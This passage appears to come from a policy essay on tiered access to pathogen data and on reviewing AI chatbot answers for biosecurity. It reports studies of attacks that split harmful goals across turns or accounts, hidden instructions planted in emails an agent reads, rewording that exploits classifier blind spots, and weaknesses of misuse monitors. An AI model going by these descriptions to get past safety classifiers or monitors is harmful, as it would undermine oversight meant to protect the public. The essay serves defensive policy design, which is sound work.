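In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, Turner (2026) applied the proposal to the early weeks of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus's spike protein attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the data from that research would probably have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Read literally, the proposal would have classified even the genome as BDL-1.

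Under the proposal, governments would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak, because sharing such data in real time can greatly benefit public health. Turner, who otherwise praises the framework, doubts that the exception would come fast enough. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread. An expert panel would have had to decide without that evidence, and the decision might have been needed before the panel could meet.

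The objection is strongest if access requires a new application each time. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories could instead have standing approval and use data on a new virus from the day the data arrived. Standing approval would have helped Moderna, but not a laboratory that had never worked on coronaviruses and wanted to start.

An automatic exception would help more people. Restrictions could lapse as soon as a health authority reported an unexplained outbreak, and the panel could then decide whether to restore them for new data. Delay by the panel would then leave the data open rather than restricted. However, anything released while they were lifted would stay public even if the outbreak proved to be a false alarm. That seems acceptable for the genome and basic measurements, but it may not be for experiments that deliberately produce more dangerous variants, so the exception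 could leave out BDL-4.

### Is it too late to control the data?

Black and colleagues used sequences that are open to anyone, and the BDL proposal would keep those sequences public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when data is public and a model is open-weight, filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them. AI agents could shorten that delay. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may help users restore capabilities that developers filtered out, or approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software.

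Supporters of tiered access argue that most of the data worth protecting doesn't exist yet. Producing it requires experiments on viruses, which take money and expertise, whereas computing power and code are widely available, so data may be easier to control. This argument is more convincing for large new sets of measurements than for sequences, because public collections already cover many known viruses. It would be weaker if a model could infer the missing measurements from public data.

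The rules would also have to apply to the people who produce the data. The new US policy on synthetic DNA covers only recipients of federal research money, and Bloomfield and colleagues want data rules to cover private laboratories too. In the interview *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Pannu and Bloomfield say American leadership is important because most high-tier data comes from the United States. A US law could therefore cover much of that data at first. In the long run, the proposal depends on every country with major biology laboratories adopting similar rules, because data restricted in one country would still be available everywhere if another country published it.

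### Who would lose access?

Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to the data but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it." Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported that a RAND strategy published in August also recommended protecting biological tools and datasets. It reported that Guerra favoured large public projects to produce data, with tiered access to the parts most open to misuse. Axios noted that restrictions could slow scientific progress.

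The delay would be worse for small laboratories. A large university has staff to classify data and complete applications, but in a small laboratory the scientist who runs the experiments would have to do this work too. Trusted research environments are expensive, especially those with enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress pay to build a shared platform, and that user fees could help pay to run it. A small laboratory might still be unable to afford the fees, so the subsidy would have to cover use as well as construction.

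Laboratories in poorer countries could be worse off. If the platform served mainly American institutions, a scientist who collected samples in an outbreak abroad might have to apply to another country's system to study similar data. BDL-3 and BDL-4 could also deter users because they involve recording how people type and recognising their faces. NTI's framework for biological AI tools raises many of the same problems of fair access, although it controls the model rather than the data.

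### Who decides which data is dangerous?

Pannu says that AI developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk, so some guess and leave out viruses altogether. A shared classification would replace this guesswork and might let developers keep harmless data that they now exclude. Classifying datasets is practical because a dataset doesn't change between retrievals, so one careful decision can serve every later user.

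But experts could easily disagree about that decision. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US rules on risky research for asking scientists what they can "reasonably" anticipate from an experiment, which committees will judge differently. Their own definitions use almost the same test, since each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" certain properties. The vaccine researcher's committee might put the antibody measurements in BDL-3, while another university's committee might put nearly identical ones in BDL-4.

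The board is supposed to turn the definitions into objective rules that name the virus families, the properties measured and the amount of data, so that two committees would reach the same answer. For example, a rule might classify antibody measurements for more than 1,000 variants from a listed family as BDL-3. A laboratory could stay below that limit by publishing two sets of 600, so the rule would have to count related datasets together.

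Even clear rules can assign data to the wrong level. To check a level, researchers could train the same model with and without that type of data, as Maiwald and colleagues did with viral proteins, and compare the results on the capabilities that cause concern. Bloomfield and colleagues call for this kind of evidence and describe their levels as hypotheses until it exists. Because tests of BDL-3 and BDL-4 data would produce models with dangerous skills, they would have to take place inside the same controlled environments as the data.

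## What changes because an answer is not a fixed record

The five data levels depend on a file that already exists, so a company can't simply apply them to chatbot answers. A committee classifying the vaccine researcher's antibody measurements can open the file, and everyone who later gets access will receive the same one. A chatbot's answer about the same virus doesn't exist until someone asks a question, so the company can't review it beforehand.

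| | Dataset | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist before the request? | Yes, so a committee can examine it before anyone applies | No, the model writes it after the request arrives |
| Is it the same the next time? | Yes, unless the provider publishes a new version | Often not, even if the user repeats the same words |
| Is one classification enough? | Yes, for each version | Only for the saved text of that answer |
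| Does anyone know how accurate it is? | Its creators can measure the errors once and publish them with the data | Tests give an average for the model, which may not hold for this answer |
| Can the provider withdraw it? | Yes, though copies may remain | The company can delete its copy, but the user has already read the answer |

A model's answer can change without anyone deciding to change it. Datasets also change, as researchers correct mistakes and add measurements, but someone decides to publish each new version, and a committee can review it first.

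A saved answer is also a record, so a company could classify it and give it to every approved user who asked the same question. The classification would cover only that text, and the model's next answer to the question could be different.

The difference in accuracy affects what a reviewer can promise. Users can allow for a known measurement error of 5% in a dataset, but if a model gets 95% of test questions right, the vaccine researcher still can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. A reviewer who releases the answer has judged its risk but may not have checked its science, so the company should tell the researcher whether the approval covers both.

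### Why the same question can get different answers

A model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next piece of text and choosing one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the choice as a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At a temperature above zero, a user who asks twice for a grey cat's name might get "Smoky" the first time and "Ash" the second. At zero, the software should always choose the most likely piece, so the answer should never change.

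In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

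The cause was the server's load. A server processes several users' requests together, and how many it handles at once can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two continuations are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model writes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such effects matter most for pieces of text with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when the model is nearly certain.

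An answer also depends on everything the model has read in the conversation. "Can I use oil instead?" gets a very different answer after a discussion of cake recipes than after a discussion of brake fluid. Attached files, stored memories and search results also affect the answer. Two scientists who type the same question may therefore get different answers if only one has attached a manuscript.

Updates can also change an answer. A model trained after astronomers announced new moons of Saturn may give a higher moon count than its predecessor. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a provider can put a new version behind the same model name without announcing it. OpenAI gives its API customers a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice some of these changes. A company can also update its filters without changing the model, as Google apparently did when Gemini 3.1 Pro became much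 stricter between May and July.

Variation between answers to the same prompt matters for biosecurity mainly when it changes whether the model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested for such changes by sending 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, with each prompt run under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draw). An AI judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts.

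Some of those changes were probably due to the judge's inconsistency, since two AI judges agreed on only 89% of the responses both labelled. The models' answers also varied most on requests for copyrighted text, and the models refused prompts with obviously harmful words more consistently, so the rate for biology could be quite different. But Larsen found that the models were least consistent on borderline requests, and dual-use questions are borderline by definition.

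### The reviewer has to approve the exact text

If a reviewer approves a held answer and the company's software then has the model write it again for the user, the user gets a text the reviewer hasn't read. If 2% of these rewritten answers contained a detail the reviewer would have removed, 500 approvals would lead to about ten wrongful releases, each with a reviewer's approval on file.

The software should therefore store the draft and release that copy. It can check for changes by computing a hash, a short code derived from the text, for both the approved draft and the text it is about to send. Changing a single letter gives a different hash, so the software can stop the release if the two hashes differ.

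Mahato built an automated version of this step. His AI moderator received the user's request and the draft answer, then chose whether to allow the draft, add a warning, remove part of it or refuse. If the moderator's reply was missing or unreadable, the software recorded a failure instead of guessing the action. A company with human reviewers needs the same rule, because an incomplete review form shouldn't count as an approval.

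If the model later rewrites an approved answer, it creates a new text. The vaccine researcher might ask for a French translation, a summary for colleagues or a table in place of the paragraphs. These are ordinary requests, but the model could add a detail while carrying them out. Sending every new version back to a specialist would be excessive. A classifier could compare each one with the approved answer and hold it only if it seemed to add something.

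### What an approval for later answers has to name

A researcher who asks follow-up questions can't wait for a specialist to review each answer, so a reviewer may want to approve some answers in advance. Because those answers don't exist yet, the reviewer has to predict what the model will produce, and that prediction is reasonable only within stated limits.

| Part of the approval | Example for the vaccine researcher | What could go wrong without it |
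|---|---|---|
| User | The researcher and one named colleague | Anyone with the login could use the approval |
| Project | A vaccine against one named virus | The researcher could use it for unrelated work |
| Subject | How antibodies recognise the virus's surface protein | It could cover questions about how the virus spreads |
| Permitted detail | Explanations and analysis of published results, but no new designs | A general question could lead to practical instructions |
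| Model version | The version that the reviewer examined | A more capable successor could reveal more in reply to the same question |
| Expiry date | Six months from approval | The approval could outlast the project or the researcher's job |

A classifier still has to check each new answer against these limits, and the system should hold any answer that falls outside them. The limit on detail is the hardest to enforce, because the classifier must estimate how much an answer would help someone do the work. Software can check the user, model version and expiry date almost perfectly.

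Naming the model version in an approval creates extra work. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 after 84 days and another after 69 more, so an approval tied to one version would have needed two renewals in about five months. The company could make renewal quicker by sending a fixed set of the project's typical questions to the new version. If the answers stayed within the permitted level of detail, the approval could carry over until its original expiry date; otherwise, the reviewer would reconsider it.

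A company would also need a way to cancel an approval early. Ashton Chew of Cornell University built a prototype for this at a hackathon. A researcher who has passed a review gets a digital credential that AI tools, DNA suppliers and DNA-printing machines can check without seeing the original application. They check who issued the credential, whether the issuer has withdrawn it, whether it belongs to the person presenting it and what work it covers. Chew tested the prototype only on invented cases. It checks who may ask but doesn't determine whether a given answer falls within the approved work.

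### When harmless answers add up

A person's birthday, town and employer may each be harmless to reveal, but together they can identify the person. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this aggregation leakage. It also describes intent drift, in which a conversation gradually moves away from its original purpose. A system that checks each answer alone can miss both, because every answer looks acceptable.

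A vaccine researcher and an attacker might collect the same series of individually harmless answers. A reviewer therefore needs to see the earlier conversation to judge what a new answer would add to what the user already has.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a biology classifier with no memory of earlier messages on 90 harmful conversations of four turns each. The classifier had flagged 51.1% of the conversations by the end of the first turn and 97.8% by the end of the third. This is a good result for a simple system, but it worked because nearly every conversation contained at least one message suspicious enough to be flagged on its own. The paper acknowledges that a user who kept every message below the threshold could still get through.

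Other systems add up the risk over a conversation. *BioShield* (2026) scores each biology request together with the recent history, and blocks it or asks the user to rephrase it if the combined risk is too high. In preliminary experiments, 22.7% of attacks spread over several messages still succeeded. Memory helps only with the history a system has access to, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines users whose accounts can't be linked.

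An agent makes the problem harder because it can take dozens of steps without a person reading any of them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring systems on about 6,200 agent transcripts. In some, a user had split a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, the harmful instruction was hidden in something the agent read, such as an email.

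Each harmful transcript was marked to show when it became dangerous. In an example about stolen passwords, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and delivers the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm counts as timely only if it comes between those two messages. One at message 1 would interrupt work that still looked innocent, and one at message 71 would come after the damage was done.

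Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at separating harmful transcripts from harmless ones. They scored 0.95 on split-up goals and 0.99 on hidden instructions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged message content scored only 0.52 on hidden instructions. Every monitor was poor at identifying when a split-up goal became dangerous.

A late alarm is still useful to a company that reviews accounts, because it can suspend the user, but a company that holds answers has to stop the answer that completes the dangerous whole. These results suggest that current monitors often fail to identify that answer. The transcripts were also largely simulated. The study's target allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which would be up to 100,000 per million harmless conversations.

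For an agent, the reviewer should look at the plan before approving steps within it. A reviewer could approve a literature search and an analysis of published data in one decision, and require a new decision if the agent asked for another tool or changed its goal. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* similarly argues that oversight should focus on the evolving plan rather than a single response. Reviewing the plan also saves the reviewer from reading, say, 60 messages when only three involve a real decision.

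### How small error rates grow with repetition

Suppose that a system wrongly releases a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 attempts. Each attempt then has a probability of 0.999 of ending safely. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them end safely is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each attempt. In general, if p is the chance of a wrongful release on each try, the chance of at least one in n tries is:

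1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%.

| Chance of a wrongful release per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A system that is ten times as accurate therefore gives roughly the same protection against ten times as many tries. The formula applies to false positives too. If a classifier wrongly stops 1% of harmless answers, an honest researcher who needs 50 answers has about a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once.

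A data committee faces a different pattern of errors because it decides once per dataset. If a thousand people retrieve the same dataset, the committee has no new chances to make a mistake. But if it wrongly leaves a dangerous dataset open, all of them get the data on the first try.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how repeating a question affects the chance of getting a harmful answer. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

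An AI judge labelled the answers, and its mistakes would accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly called one safe answer in 10,000 harmful would produce at least one false alarm for about 63% of the questions. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, but some answers labelled harmful may have been safe. The test also covered models without separate classifiers, so the percentages don't apply to services such as Claude or ChatGPT. They do show that one safe answer to a question is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

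### Why real errors are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. Neither is true of a person trying to get past a safeguard. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) allow for unequal chances by giving each request its own probability, p<sub>i</sub>, so the chance of at least one harmful answer becomes 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>). They found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

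Suppose two systems each release a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries on average. One is erratic and has a 0.1% chance of failing on every try, whatever the wording. The other has a blind spot and always fails on one wording in 1,000, but never on the rest. A user who picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting a dangerous answer from the erratic system, but only a 0.1% chance from the system with the blind spot. If the user tries 1,000 random wordings instead, the chance is about 63% for both. The blind spot is then more dangerous, because the user can reuse the wording that worked and get a dangerous answer every time.

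Real systems combine the two kinds of failure. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change a question's probability of getting a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Users also learn from refusals, so their later tries are better than random ones. A human reviewer who accepts a false cover story once will probably accept it again, but may reject every similar request after recognising the story as false.

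A company can estimate some of this risk before releasing a model. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to show that rare failures are likely but too rough for setting a precise limit, since true rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 would justify very different limits.

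Limits on repeated requests reduce n. If the company allows 20 tries at a dangerous request instead of 1,000 and p is 0.001, the chance of at least one wrongful release falls from 63% to about 2%. But a user with 50 accounts still gets 1,000 tries, so a limit works best where the company has verified who each user is. The limit should also count requests on the same subject together so that a user can't reset the count by rewording the question.

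The company can also keep a fixed record of its responses instead of generating a new response each time. When a request closely matches an earlier one, the system can return the earlier decision and, if a reviewer released an answer, the saved text. Users then gain nothing by simply repeating a request, but a wrong refusal becomes permanent unless the researcher can appeal or supply new evidence.

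Limits should apply only to requests that a classifier has flagged or a reviewer has refused, so that a virologist can still ask hundreds of ordinary questions a week.

### Records that let someone check a decision later

An auditor can reopen a dataset to check a committee's decision about it, but can't reliably recreate an AI answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's 4o-mini was asked the same question 1,000 times with the same random seed, its answers still diverged in places. A log containing only the question and the settings would therefore be inadequate.

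To check a release later, an auditor would need:

- The request, the earlier conversation, and any files or search results the model had read.
- The model version, its settings, and the versions of the classifiers and their rules.
- The exact draft that the reviewer read and the exact text that the user received.
- The classifiers' scores, the reviewer's decision and reasons, and the evidence about the user.
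- The terms of any earlier approval that covered the answer.

For an agent, Homeland Security Newswire also recommends logging the original objective, each change of plan, the tools the agent used and each time a person approved, refused or overrode a step. It says a company should keep these records for a limited time and restrict who can read them.

The company that makes the decisions also keeps the log, and could quietly change an entry after something went wrong. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, RAND, June 2026) proposes a way to make such changes detectable in records from software that helps scientists design biological sequences. A DNA supplier that receives a sequence can't easily tell whether its designer had a safe purpose, and ordinary documentation is easy to alter and differs from tool to tool. NTI (2025) had suggested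 sending a design's origin, editing history and intended use along with the sequence. The RAND proposal would make this kind of record hard to falsify afterwards.

It combines three existing techniques. In hash chaining, each new entry contains the hash of the one before, so if someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. A key tied to a particular piece of hardware signs the entries, so their creator cannot easily deny having made them. The entries then go into a log that accepts additions but no changes or deletions.

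The same techniques would work for a log of reviewed answers. They would show that the company had not rewritten a decision, but not that the decision was right. They also would not catch an entry that was false when someone signed it, such as a reviewer's claim to have read an answer they had only skimmed.

Hashes could also ease the conflict between privacy and auditing. Chew's prototype keeps a chained log that omits users' prompts, biological sequences and reviewers' notes. An auditor could use such a log to verify that a valid approval existed, but not to judge the answer. If a drug company kept the full text on its own computers and the AI company kept only the hash, an auditor could ask the drug company for the text and use the hash to confirm that it was the version the reviewer approved. This would fail if the drug company deleted the text, so the approval should require it to keep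 a copy.

Berke and colleagues consider the technical parts mature and expect the main obstacles to lie elsewhere:

- No organisation yet has the authority and rules to run a log that many companies and laboratories share.
- The requirement would burden some researchers much more than others.
- Institutions have few people who could read the records and act on them.

They recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology. They also want DNA suppliers to try the system voluntarily, regulators to consider how it would fit existing rules on dual-use research, and toolmakers to identify problems early. For AI answers, the most serious obstacle may be the shortage of people to read the records, because a company could collect millions of them. Auditors could check a random sample, all releases on the most dangerous subjects, and every decision that a later incident called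 into question.

### Could a company classify the model instead?

There is a good argument for reviewing the model instead of its individual answers. A model version is a file of numbers that stays the same until someone changes it, so experts could test it, assign it a risk level and decide who may use it, as they would with a dataset. Carter and Butchello propose this for biological AI tools. Answers to approved users would then need no review.

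The variation between answers is also partly the company's choice. When Thinking Machines Lab changed its software so that server load no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. A company willing to accept slower answers could offer a fixed version that always gave the same answer to the same input. With that version, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating a request word for word, and an auditor could recreate an old answer.

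But identical inputs are rare, and nobody can review every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Experts therefore have to classify a model by a sample of its answers or by the worst thing they think it can do.

This works well for a narrow tool because its outputs are all of one kind, but no single level suits every answer from a general chatbot.

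Access through a company's servers can also change what the fixed version does. Some services let customers train a model further on their own data, which produces a model the experts never classified. Search and laboratory tools can let a model do more with the same weights. Carter and Butchello also recommend monitoring requests to hosted tools, so even their framework doesn't rely on the risk level alone.

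Classifying the version is essential when users can download it, because the developer then has no answers to review. The decision also has to cover the model's code and training data. Carter and Butchello point out that someone with both and enough computing power can create an equivalent model, so restricting the weights does little if the data is open.

For a hosted model, review of the model version and review of its answers can work together. The version's risk level would determine who may use it and how closely the company monitors them, and answer review would handle requests whose risk doesn't match that level. A general model that can help with advanced virology needs both kinds of review, though a narrow, low-risk tool might need no answer review.

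### Which data-access rules carry over

The data rule closest to answer review is the check on results before they leave a trusted research environment. Like AI answers, those results can't be classified in advance, because they don't exist until a scientist runs an analysis. Bloomfield and colleagues value monitoring for unusual downloads partly because it doesn't require reading the content, but that advantage largely disappears with answers, because the content is often the only sign that something is wrong.

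| Rule for pathogen data | Does it work for answers? | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the user's identity and institution | Carries over | Apply the same checks |
| Check results before they leave the secure environment | Carries over | Review the exact text and release that copy |
| Guarantee deadlines and neutral appeals | Carries over | Set much shorter deadlines |
| Tie access to a named project | Needs changing | Add the subject, permitted detail, model version and expiry date |
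| Log who used the data and when | Needs changing | Save the answer and its context, because nobody can reliably recreate them |
| Limit the amount a user can download | Needs changing | Count repeated and related attempts rather than the amount of text |
| Watch for unusual downloads or logins | Needs changing | Also examine what the answers or the agent's actions add up to |
| Withdraw access after misuse | Needs changing | Stop future answers, and accept that the user keeps the earlier ones |
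| Classify the material before anyone can request it | Fails for answers | Classify subjects and model versions in advance, then check each answer |
| Let one classification serve every later user | Fails, except for a saved answer | Judge each new text with its user and conversation |
| Plant decoy records that honest users would rarely open | Fails | Watch the requests instead, because there is no collection of answers to browse |
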